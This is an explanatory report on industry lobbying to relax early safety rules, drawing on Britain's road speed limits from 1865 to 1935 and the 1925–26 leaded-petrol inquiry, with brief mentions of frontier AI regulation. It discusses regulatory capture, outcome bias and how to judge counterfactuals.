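# When industries lobby to loosen early safety rules: what followed in cars, aircraft, drugs and chemicals, and what it suggests for AI

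## What counts as loosening an early safety rule, and how can the result be judged?

Governments often write safety rules for a new industry before anyone has measured its dangers. Firms then lobby to loosen them, sometimes successfully. This happened with motor cars, airliners, medicines and industrial chemicals, mostly long enough ago that the results are on record. Those results are relevant now because developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them) are also asking for looser rules.

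An early precautionary rule is a safety rule that a government makes while a technology is new and the evidence of its harm is thin or disputed. In international law, the reasoning behind such rules is called the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, identify three elements that this wording shares with later ones: a possible harm, some real ground for concern, and action before there is certainty. Under weak versions of the principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, while strong versions may require a firm to prove its activity safe before starting. Garnett and Parsons compared 15 European laws and court decisions and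 found no clear threshold for how much evidence, or how grave a hazard, should trigger precaution.

An early safety rule should change as knowledge does, so loosening it can be the proper outcome. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission advised regulators to keep a precautionary measure while the science is incomplete and the risk too high, and to review and amend it as the science advances. Under the Commission's reading of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, such measures are provisional and last until knowledge improves, with no fixed end date.

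A relaxation, then, is any change that makes such a rule weaker. It takes several forms:

- Repeal: Parliament's Road Traffic Act of 1930 did away with Britain's 20-mile-an-hour limit for cars.
- A higher limit: an Act of 1896 let light motor vehicles in Britain travel at up to 14 miles an hour, where earlier law had allowed road locomotives 4.
- An exemption: in 1994 the US Congress freed the ingredients of dietary supplements from the approval that food additives need.
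- A delay: in 1977 Congress put off a ban on the sweetener saccharin that the Food and Drug Administration had proposed.
- A ban on further rules: since 2004 American law has, with narrow exceptions, kept the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft.
- Delegation, in which a regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff carry out safety checks on its behalf: Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner.
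- Preemption, in which national law overrides state laws: as Carpenter and Moss (2014) recount in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

Preemption weakens protection only where the national law is laxer than the state laws it displaces. "Floor" preemption sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. Any of these changes can also be a conditional relaxation, in which the regulator loosens a rule in steps and makes each step depend on measured safety results. The Federal Aviation Administration did this from 1985, when it began to let two-engined airliners fly further from the nearest airport.

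### Why firms ask, and why regulators agree

Industries usually seek looser rules to cut costs. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter think that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. They reason that lower compliance costs benefit every firm in an industry, so firms can easily agree on that message, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out helps some firms and hurts others.

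Delay also costs money. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative burden of federal review, including the wait. Firms also point to foreign rivals who work under looser rules. Sometimes they complain that legislators wrote the rule for a different machine. Britain's first road rules, for example, were written for heavy steam engines but also covered light petrol cars. This last complaint deserves the closest attention, because a rule aimed at the wrong machine may not address the danger at all, whereas an expensive, slow rule can still be worth having.

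A regulator may agree to loosen a rule because the evidence has improved, or because the rule never did much for the public. Stigler's study of truck limits is an example of the second. In the early 1930s every American state capped the size and weight of trucks. Caps can protect roads from damage by heavy trucks, but Stigler found that they were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best with trains, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Those two factors and road quality accounted for about half the variation between the 48 states in the limit for four-wheel trucks. They accounted for only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, and road quality, the one factor that represented the general public's interest, was no longer statistically significant. Texas and Louisiana allowed 7,000 pounds of payload on trucks that served two or more railway stations,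 and 14,000 on trucks that served only one, which therefore took no traffic from the railway. Loosening a rule like that would have helped the public, whoever lobbied for it.

*Regulatory reform results and challenges* (2024) credits the removal of unnecessary economic regulation with gains in innovation and consumer welfare. Its examples include the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw railways and trucking. We can't learn much about safety rules from either example, though. Congress kept the safety rules for airliners when it deregulated fares.

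### Regulatory capture

The bad reasons for agreeing to loosen a rule are known as regulatory capture, where a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The idea owes most to Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's claim is too sweeping, and a fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket cites it as its prime example of his overclaiming.

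The idea of capture is also hard to apply to relaxations, because weaker safety rules are not among the four things Stigler said industries want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, a hold over substitute products, and fixed prices. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get a regulation weakened below what the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Firms can do this by offering the prospect of jobs or campaign money, or by threatening legal and political trouble. Officials may also spend so long with people in the industry that they come to see its problems as the industry does, which is the hardest route to prove.

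Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture must state what the public interest was, in terms an opponent could refute; show that policy moved away from it; and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry gained is not enough. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains a prediction and no evidence of what the Commission did.

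Complexity also makes the result harder to judge. Moss and Carpenter report Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of a complicated industry need specialised information that only the industry has. Their decisions may then favour the industry even when they act in good faith, and the result may still be better than either a ban or no regulation. An agency that takes a manufacturer's word about a new engine is in this position, as is one that takes an AI developer's word about a new model.

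Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express with an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having when *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is weak while *B* − *K* − *C* stays at or above *η*, and strong once it falls below. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs 60 and the threshold 10. Capture is then weak if it causes a loss of 30 or less, and strong if the loss is greater. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Where it does occur, they do not think abolishing the regulation is always the cure, since a safety rule that an industry has made ineffective might instead be replaced with one that works.

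They think a relaxation that an elected legislature votes for is less likely to count as capture than one that an agency makes on its own authority, because voters can punish legislators. This matters for several of the cases below, since many of the best-known relaxations were Acts of Parliament or Congress. An Act can do as much damage as a captured agency, but a charge of capture is about how a decision was made, and the harm that followed needs separate evidence.

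### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case, whether it ended well or badly:

1. What did the rule prevent, or what was it meant to prevent?
2. What evidence did the people who loosened it have at the time?
3. What happened afterwards?
4. What would probably have happened had the rule stayed as it was? This is the counterfactual.
5. What would keeping the rule have cost?

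The European Environment Agency set a precedent for this in its 2001 collection of case studies on hazards from asbestos to mad cow disease. It asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what regulators did and when, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons followed. The editors report in *Twelve late lessons* that contributors had the most trouble with the costs and benefits. They also doubt that anyone can credibly reduce pros and cons to a single figure, since the gains and losses are of different kinds and fall on different people. That seems right for relaxations too, so the verdicts below are in words rather than numbers.

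The counterfactual is harder still. Cropper, Fraas and Morgenstern (2017), in *Looking backward to move regulations forward*, explain that nobody can observe what regulated firms would have done without the regulation. Researchers can only infer it, ideally from similar firms that the rule did not cover. One of the paper's examples is a 1998 American rule on toxic pollution from pulp and paper mills. Researchers compared covered mills with uncovered ones and found that toxic air pollutants fell by only about half as much as the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted. The agency seems not to have allowed fully for cuts that many mills were already making under state or voluntary programmes.

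If deaths fall after a government loosens a safety rule, that doesn't show the loosening was harmless. Brakes, engines or hospitals may have been improving all along, and deaths might have fallen further had the rule stayed. Loosening can also look harmful when deaths rise only because more people are using the technology. A comparison group would settle much of this. Cropper and colleagues describe a programme that capped nitrogen oxide emissions only in the eastern and midwestern states and only in summer. Researchers could therefore use other states and seasons for comparison, and they estimated that the programme prevented about 2,500 deaths each summer. Most relaxations don't allow such a clear comparison, because a parliament changes the law for the whole country on one day. Historians then have to rely on earlier trends or a neighbouring country.

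Claims about what a rule costs have the same weakness. *Understanding Regulatory Innovation* (2017) reviewed schemes in several countries that require regulators to remove old rules whenever they add new ones. None of the governments had shown that its scheme made the economy more efficient, and even the claimed savings were hard to check without a clear counterfactual. Every US administration since Carter's has urged agencies to reassess their existing rules, but *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) finds that these reviews rarely measure the costs and benefits of the original rule.

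### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Knowing how a decision turned out makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this on 20 students. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student rated two versions, presented well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. The average rating was 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death, although the physician faced the same odds in both.

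In 140 matched pairs of ratings, students scored the version with the good ending higher 44 percent of the time and the version with the bad ending higher 9 percent of the time. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count. The sample was only 20 students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the same effect.

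Baron and Hershey accept two uses of outcomes as evidence about decisions. If an outsider does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. In a run of similar decisions, each result also improves the estimate of the odds for the next. This is a major advantage of loosening a rule conditionally. A regulator who lets airlines fly a little further from an airport and then counts engine failures learns more about the risk before taking the next step. A government that abolishes a limit overnight gets only one result, and a good one shows only that a good outcome was possible.

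A relaxation can end well despite poor evidence for it, or badly despite decent evidence. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that turned out to destroy the ozone layer, are hard to judge. They were less hazardous in ordinary use than the substances they replaced, and no scientist proposed a mechanism for ozone loss until 1974, so someone who approved them in the 1930s might claim bad luck. The European Environment Agency's editors are less forgiving. They point out that people could have known from the start that the chemicals were new, persisted and would spread everywhere. "The evidence at the time" therefore has to include what a careful person could have noticed, as well as what the official file contained.

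### Three verdicts

The outcome of each relaxation gets one of three verdicts. The relaxation is vindicated if later evidence shows little added harm for the benefit gained, harmful if later evidence shows serious added harm, and undetermined if the evidence is still inconclusive. The quality of the decision is a separate judgement, based on what people knew when they made it.

A false positive is a rule against a risk that proves not to exist, and a false negative is a real risk that regulators did not act on. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) accept a false positive only if regulators acted on the suspicion and later science showed with high confidence, which they put at 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four of the 88 alleged examples they examined met this standard. Removing a false positive will almost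 always count as "vindicated". But a relaxation can also count as vindicated when the risk was real, provided the benefit was large and the added harm small. Faster approval of a medicine is the obvious candidate, since patients can die waiting.

The result should be judged "undetermined" when the evidence is too thin to show either harm or safety. Some harm appears years after exposure, so short studies miss it. The European Environment Agency's collection includes diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic hormone whose damage showed up in the children of the patients who took it. Evidence may also be missing because nobody looked. British officials kept citing the absence of evidence about mad cow disease when the research that could have supplied it had not begun. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but the study of whether cows passed it to their calves started in 1989, and it eventually showed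 that they did. Reviewers can also be too quick to find harm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review of the 88 alleged false alarms labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without proof of any actual or potential harm.

The cases in this report were chosen because they left enough evidence to examine, so they are not a random sample of relaxations. Records of this kind tend to overrepresent disasters. Every case in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume was a false negative, meaning a hazard that was wrongly treated as safe. Its editors invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Baron and Hershey similarly note that governments seldom set up a commission to study a policy that turned out well. Including relaxations that went well corrects some of this bias, but a handful of well-documented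 cases still cannot show how often relaxations do harm.

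## Did British roads become more dangerous when speed rules were lifted?

Britain had speed limits for motor vehicles before it had motor cars. In 1861 Parliament limited steam traction engines, the heavy machines that hauled loads and pulled ploughs, to 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns. The Locomotives Act of 1865 cut these limits to 4 and 2. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help them get their horses past. These rules were cautious but not silly for an engine that could weigh 14 tons and fill a narrow lane. Some writers blame the railways and the horse-carriage trade for the low limits, which would make them similar to the truck limits that Stigler studied. Others dispute this.

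Parliament removed the flag requirement from national law in 1878. Someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle, though now only 20 yards ahead, and some counties still required a flag in their bylaws. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout*, a short official history, gives the version most people know, in which cars followed a pedestrian with a flag until 1896.

The rules applied to cars by accident, because courts held that a "locomotive" was any vehicle not powered by a person's legs or a horse. A light petrol car was therefore subject to the same rules as a 14-ton engine. In October 1895 police in Farnham, Surrey, stopped a small petrol car that John Henry Knight had built. Magistrates fined Knight and the driver half a crown each, plus costs.

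By then a campaign to change the law was under way. Sir David Salomons, the mayor of Tunbridge Wells and a motoring enthusiast, put on Britain's first motor show that month and spent many hours advising officials on what the law should be. Other campaigners had money at stake, including Harry Lawson, a company promoter who had bought the British patents for the Daimler engine and needed roads to use it on.

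Their evidence was mostly the example of other countries. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the bill, told the Commons in June 1896 that the existing law had left England greatly behind America and France, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. Nobody had British accident figures for cars, since there were hardly any cars. In the Lords debate in April, a speaker admitted to "legislating somewhat in the dark" about the right weight limit (Hansard). The final Act covered vehicles under three tons. It set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour but let the Local Government Board, Chaplin's department, choose a lower one, and the Board chose 12. When an MP proposed putting a limit of 10 in the Act itself, Chaplin asked for the amendment to be dropped, saying that the subject was new and more experience might help (Hansard).

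### Did the red flag law hold back British carmaking?

People still cite the red flag law as a warning against early safety rules, lately including rules for AI. They usually say it crippled the British car industry, which then lost the business to France and Germany.

The dates don't fit well with the claim that the old law held back British motoring. Evelyn Ellis, a friend of the British Daimler promoters, made the country's first long car journey in July 1895, in a vehicle imported from France. The new Act took effect on 14 November 1896, so the old law could have kept an existing British car off the road for about sixteen months. Enforcement during those months was patchy. Ellis drove around England trying to provoke a prosecution, but the authorities did not prosecute him. Lawson floated one motor company and launched another before Parliament changed the law.

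The claim is more plausible for the ten years before that. French and German engineers were developing light motor vehicles from the 1880s, and a British engineer with the same idea would have known that the law made such a vehicle nearly useless. That might explain why Britain had so few cars for the law to obstruct. But the inventions could also have come from Germany for reasons unrelated to British roads, and we can't know how many British engineers the law deterred. Lawson's investors were presumably betting on repeal, so their investment doesn't settle the question either. The Acts of 1861 and 1865 can't have ended the steam carriages of the 1830s, which had almost vanished by 1860. British makers probably lost a year or so of sales because of the law, and perhaps some earlier interest. There is little evidence for a larger effect except the word of people who wanted the law changed,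 several of whom stood to profit.

Relaxing the rule was still justified. Keeping it would have held cars to walking pace, which amounts to a ban, and the 1896 Act replaced it with a limit close to the speed of a fast horse. The added harm in the early years must have been small, because there were so few vehicles. This is an inference, since Hansard (1936) gives no count of road deaths before 1926, and its earliest accident total, 27,161, is for 1909, after the limit had changed again. Thousands of people died on the roads each year by the late 1920s, but blaming the 1896 Act for those deaths assumes that Britain could have kept its cars behind a pedestrian for thirty years.

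### A limit that nobody obeyed

The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the limit to 20 miles an hour. Parliament meant it to last three years, then kept renewing it and finally made it permanent. Cars soon became capable of much higher speeds. *To the Limit*, an online history of British speed limits, recounts that police set speed traps and motorists founded the Automobile Association to warn members about them. The first official proposal to end the limit came from a Royal Commission of 1905, which wanted to abolish it for light cars and set a limit of 12 miles an hour in places needing caution, such as towns and villages, according to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*.

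A second Royal Commission reported in 1929 that fewer than one person in a thousand kept to the speed limit. The Spectator's *Safer Roads* (1929) put the figure closer to one in a million. The Commission proposed abolishing the limit for cars and motorcycles and punishing dangerous driving much more heavily instead.

In February 1930 Herbert Morrison, the Labour transport minister, argued in the Commons for changing the speed law, saying that almost everyone broke it, very probably including every MP in the chamber (Hansard, 1930). The police tolerated this because the public did, and Morrison held that Parliament must either enforce a law or change it. He thought raising the limit to 30 or 40 miles an hour would be worse than useless, because drivers would assume that speed was generally safe, when even 5 miles an hour could be dangerous on a blind corner. The bill therefore dealt with how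 people drove, with up to four months in prison for dangerous driving and a lesser offence of careless driving. Morrison also wanted mobile police to chase bad drivers instead of stationary constables, according to British Official Wireless' *Proposal to Abolish Speed Limit*. Buses and lorries kept their limits because they were heavier and harder to control, and because employers might push their drivers to hurry.

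Morrison's argument was weakest on safety. When he said that strictly enforcing the 20 mph limit would worsen congestion, an MP called out that there would be fewer accidents. Morrison replied only that nobody should assume so.

Motorists' organisations influenced the repeal, though it is hard to say how much. Morrison thanked them for their advice. Interwar London, a blog post that draws on several historians of motoring law, attributes abolition to social class. It says wealthy drivers found working-class constables treating them as criminals, and built a coalition that successfully lobbied to end the limit. The organisations also lobbied on details, and in July 1930 they were pressing for the police to give accused drivers fuller particulars of the charge (Hansard (1930)). Wilfrid Ashley, Morrison's Conservative predecessor, went further and moved to bar ministers from imposing a limit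 by regulation on the vehicles the Act had freed from one (Hansard (1930)).

This falls short of regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The lobby got what it wanted, but two Royal Commissions 24 years apart had recommended the same thing, and so had most of the people Ashley consulted on a draft bill in 1927. The exceptions he named were the Metropolitan Police, the London County Council and a strong minority of chief constables in the county boroughs, the larger towns. Their objections deserved more attention than they got, because many of the objectors were responsible for crowded streets. MPs also had a personal interest in the decision, since none of them kept to the speed limit.

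### What happened to road deaths

Cars had no speed limit from the start of 1931. In April 1934 Sir William Brass, an MP who opposed any new limit, asked for the deaths and vehicle numbers on either side of the change, and Hansard (1934) gives the answer:

- 1930: 7,305 deaths and 2,287,326 licensed vehicles, or 3.19 deaths per 1,000 vehicles.
- 1931: 6,691 deaths and 2,213,722 licensed vehicles, or 3.02 deaths per 1,000 vehicles.

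In the first year without a speed limit, deaths fell by 8 percent and deaths per vehicle by 5 percent. Brass suggested that bringing back a limit would therefore be useless. The government's spokesman, Lieutenant-Colonel Headlam, rightly refused to draw any conclusion. Deaths had risen by 9 percent in 1930, so the fall only returned them to about their 1929 level, with five fewer deaths. The longer run of figures, mostly from Hansard's *Road Accidents*, shows how little can be concluded from comparing two years.

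| Year | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 4,886 | 133,888 |
| 1927 | 5,329 | 148,575 |
| 1928 | 6,138 | 164,838 |
| 1929 | 6,696 | 170,917 |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 177,895 |
| 1931 | 6,691 | 202,119 |
| 1932 | 6,667 | 206,450 |
| 1933 | 7,125 | 216,401 |
| 1934 | 7,343 | 231,603 |
| 1935 | 6,521 | 218,798 |

Deaths in 1931 were below the earlier trend, which is a stronger argument for abolition than Brass's, but lifting the limit need not have been the cause. Deaths had risen by about 600 a year from 1926 to 1930, while the 20-mile-an-hour limit was in force. Had that continued, roughly 7,900 people would have died in 1931, some 1,200 more than did. But the number of vehicles fell that year, and Oliver Stanley, Morrison's successor but one as transport minister, credited part of the improvement to that and part to the publicity around the bill (Hansard's *Road Traffic Bill*). The Act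 had also brought in the heavier penalties.

Injuries, by contrast, rose by 14 percent in 1931, after rising by about 4 percent in each of the two years before. The rate rose from 78 to 91 per 1,000 vehicles. Faster cars may have been hitting more people. Some of the rise may also have come from increased reporting, since the same Act made drivers insure against injuring others, which gave victims a new reason to report minor injuries.

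Deaths had climbed to 7,343 by 1934, but that was only 38 more than in 1930, which is less damning than the usual account of Parliament hurrying to undo its mistake. The Ashburton Guardian's *Roads Safer* (1936) reported a broadcast in which Leslie Hore-Belisha, who followed Stanley as minister, put the 1934 toll at 99 people killed or injured per 1,000 vehicles. That implies about 2.4 million vehicles and 3.0 deaths per 1,000, the same death rate as in 1931.

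Most of the rise in deaths was among cyclists. Between 1932 and 1934 their deaths went up by nearly 50 percent, against just over 4 percent for pedestrians and about 2 percent for people in other vehicles, according to Hansard (1935). The cycling news site road.cc reports that cyclist deaths reached 1,536 in 1934, the highest figure on record. These figures imply that about 500 more cyclists died in 1934 than in 1932, roughly three quarters of the whole increase in road deaths. Faster cars may have caused this, or more people may have been cycling. Records of how much people cycled only begin in 1949, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

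### The 30-mile-an-hour limit

Stanley's bill of 1934 set a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, defined by their street lighting, and introduced a driving test for new drivers. Stanley still thought Morrison had been right to abolish the old limit, and drafted the bill so that no minister could extend the new one to the whole country without going back to Parliament. The motoring organisations had gladly accepted Morrison's bargain, but met the driving test with what Stanley called "complete hostility".

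The 1930 debate had largely missed the argument for a speed limit in towns. Morrison had wanted to punish people who drove dangerously. Stanley pointed out that a careful driver doing 40 could still kill a child who ran off the pavement, and a coroner would probably blame the child. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths happened in built-up areas. Oxford had been trying a 30-mile-an-hour limit since November 1933, and Brass noted that the police there had prosecuted 164 people for speeding but only two of them for reckless driving as well. Brass took this to show that speeding wasn't necessarily dangerous. It also shows that a law against reckless driving would not have covered the other 162, who on Stanley's argument could still have killed someone.

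The limit took effect on 18 March 1935. Over the next eight weeks, deaths were 15 percent lower than in the same weeks of 1934, although there were 12 percent more vehicles (Hansard (1935)). But Hore-Belisha told MPs that casualties had already been declining for weeks before the limit began (Hansard (1935)). From January to March they were 6 percent lower than a year earlier, even though the limit was in force for only the last two weeks (Hansard (1935)).

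Hansard (1936) has a better comparison, between the 52 weeks before the limit and the 52 weeks after it. In town police districts, where the limit generally applied, deaths fell by 18.6 percent, from 3,392 to 2,761. In county districts they fell by 10.3 percent, from 3,957 to 3,550. If town deaths had fallen only as fast as county deaths, about 3,040 people would have died in the towns, roughly 280 more than did. The comparison is imperfect, though. Many county districts contained built-up areas with the same limit, which would make the estimate too low. London and other towns were also getting pedestrian crossings, which would make it too high. In London, deaths over nine weeks fell by 32 percent, about twice the national rate. When an MP asked whether the crossings deserved the credit, Hore-Belisha did not say how much of the fall was due to them.

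London's police commissioner found that the 30 miles an hour limit in towns had not caused the feared increase in congestion, and that traffic was more orderly (Hansard (1935)). Outside towns, cars had no limit until December 1965, when pile-ups in fog on the new motorways led the government to try 70 miles an hour. The trial was meant to last four months, but accident rates fell and ministers kept the limit.

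It is unclear whether lifting the 20-mile-an-hour limit in 1930 made British roads more dangerous. Drivers would presumably have gone on ignoring the limit if Parliament had kept it, and deaths per vehicle hardly changed in the years after Parliament abolished it. The decision looks worse than the outcome, because Parliament could have kept a limit in towns, as the Commission of 1905 had suggested. In 1930 the police who dealt with the most crowded streets were among those who wanted a limit. If the estimate of 280 lives a year is anywhere near right, about a thousand people may have died because towns had no limit that drivers would respect until 1935.

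## How did leaded petrol return to sale in 1926, and what did that cost?

Leaded petrol went off sale in the United States in May 1925, after the additive had killed some of the workers who made it. It returned in 1926, after a government committee found no good reason to ban it. The fuel did its harm so slowly that scientists took about fifty years to measure it, whereas British ministers could count road deaths within weeks of changing a speed limit.

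### Engine knock and tetraethyl lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but at high compression ordinary petrol burns much too fast, causing an audible knock that can damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, said the petrol then burned at sixty or seventy times the normal rate, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He could already build more efficient engines, but the public would not accept them because of the knock.

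According to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's 2005 history of the fuel, Kettering's laboratory began searching for an additive in 1916 and found tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, in December 1921. Treating a gallon took two to four grams and cost about a penny. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who managed the laboratory, calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year.

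Scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned Kettering and Midgley that the fuel might be dangerous, and the Public Health Service asked whether it might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied in December 1922 that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale as "Ethyl" on 1 February 1923.

### Deaths, bans and a voluntary halt

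The first victims were the men who made the concentrated lead additive. Seven died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and southern New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, and few outsiders noticed. Then, in late October 1924, five men died within a week at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Some became so violent that they needed straitjackets, and some snatched at winged insects that weren't there. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths in all: seven at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and two or more at Dayton.

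New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. These bans were early precautionary rules, since nobody had shown that the diluted fuel had hurt any motorist. The main evidence came from the federal Bureau of Mines, which had exposed animals to exhaust and reported on 31 October 1924 that dangerous amounts of lead were unlikely to build up in streets. General Motors had paid for the work, under a contract that let it control the results and when they came out. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. The World, a New York newspaper, reported in May 1925 that such criticism had pushed the Public Health Service towards an independent study.

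On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, stopped distributing it. Two weeks later Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told a conference that no federal law gave his service power over such a product, even if it proved injurious. Only states and cities could restrict it. He added that he had been assured no police measures would be needed if the fuel harmed the public. A federal finding against the fuel would therefore have depended mainly on the makers keeping their promise to respect it.

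### The conference of May 1925

The conference met in Washington on 20 May 1925 and lasted one day. Kettering argued for the additive on grounds of efficiency, saying that alcohols and some other fuels ran at high compression without knocking, but that paraffin-type petrol, which made up most of the supply, did not. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive a "gift from heaven" and did not feel that a possible hazard justified giving it up.

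Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gases, led the opposition. According to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, in the first days after Bayway he mistakenly believed that the public would breathe the undiluted additive, and he warned that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could drive passers-by mad. By the spring of 1925 he had a much better argument. In a speech quoted in Mielke (2018), *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. He told the conference that 999 in 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise a mild case in someone who had inhaled the lead.

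Howard wanted proof of harm before giving up a valuable product, and Henderson doubted that ordinary medicine could supply it in time. The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to investigate and report by 1 January 1926 if possible. Only public money was to fund the work, and labour was to be represented at the public conference that heard the results.

### The study of 252 men

Two members of the committee, both from Harvard, already had doubts about the fuel. Reid Hunt had warned General Motors privately, and David Edsall held that lead dust in a workplace was plainly a hazard. The committee first met in June 1925. To save time, it looked for people who had been using leaded petrol for years, and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some firms still had stocks. J. P. Leake of the Public Health Service ran the study.

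Leake's team examined 252 adult men in five groups. The first physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and none of the others knew his group. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) relied mainly on the amount of lead in the men's faeces, in milligrams per gram of ash, and on stippling, dark specks in red blood cells that lead poisoning can cause. The team also tested forearm strength, because lead can weaken the muscles that raise the wrist, but learned little from it.

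| Group | Men | Work | Over 0.1 mg of lead | Over 0.3 mg of lead | Stippled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, ordinary petrol | 35% | 6% | 12% |
| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded petrol | 34% | 2% | 12% |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station staff, ordinary petrol | 47% | 6% | 24% |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station staff, leaded petrol | 71% | 15% | 46% |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 98% | 83% | 93% |

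Drivers who used leaded petrol had practically the same results as drivers who did not. Garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol showed more lead and more stippling of their red blood cells than those who did not, and the committee thought the fuel was probably responsible. The effect was small compared with that in lead factory workers. Doctors found clear symptoms of poisoning in the factory workers, but none that they could attribute to leaded petrol.

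These percentages come from very few men. The lead figures for group C are consistent with only 17 samples, so the 6 percent above 0.3 milligrams is one man. In group D, eight of 54 men were above that level, six of them in the more heavily exposed half. Stippling was found in 5 of 21 men in one garage group and 26 of 57 in the other. None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual test, but a study this small could have missed a sizeable effect.

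The drivers' result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Drivers in group A used ordinary petrol but worked on the streets of Dayton, where leaded cars had been running since 1923. Comparing them with group B could show the effect of a man's own car, but not of the lead everyone on the street was breathing. The sample was also skewed towards healthy men. The investigators acknowledged in *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, a 1926 Public Health Service document, that anyone the fuel had injured might already have left the job. They tried to correct for this by asking the men in confidence, as well as local doctors and labour leaders, about rumoured injuries, but found no cases.

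The committee studied no women or children. The men's median exposure was about two years, and the committee said its negative result applied only to exposures of that length.

To judge the risk to the general public, Hunt made what he called a very tentative estimate of lead in street air, about 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre. He relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which reported that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. By the early 1970s, levels above 2 micrograms were common in American cities, a hundred times his figure. Some of the difference came from growth in traffic, which Hunt could not have measured in 1925.

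### "No good grounds"

The committee reported on 17 January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that the fuel contained no more than one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,500 and that proper regulations controlled its distribution. Two days later a second conference adopted the report unanimously. Hamilton and two labour representatives attended, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

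The committee gave nearly as much space to its doubts as to its conclusions. It conceded that it had studied few people for a short time. It warned that wider use might create conditions quite unlike those in Ohio, and that the slight storage of lead it had seen might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It therefore said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it, and expected the states to change their rules as results came in.

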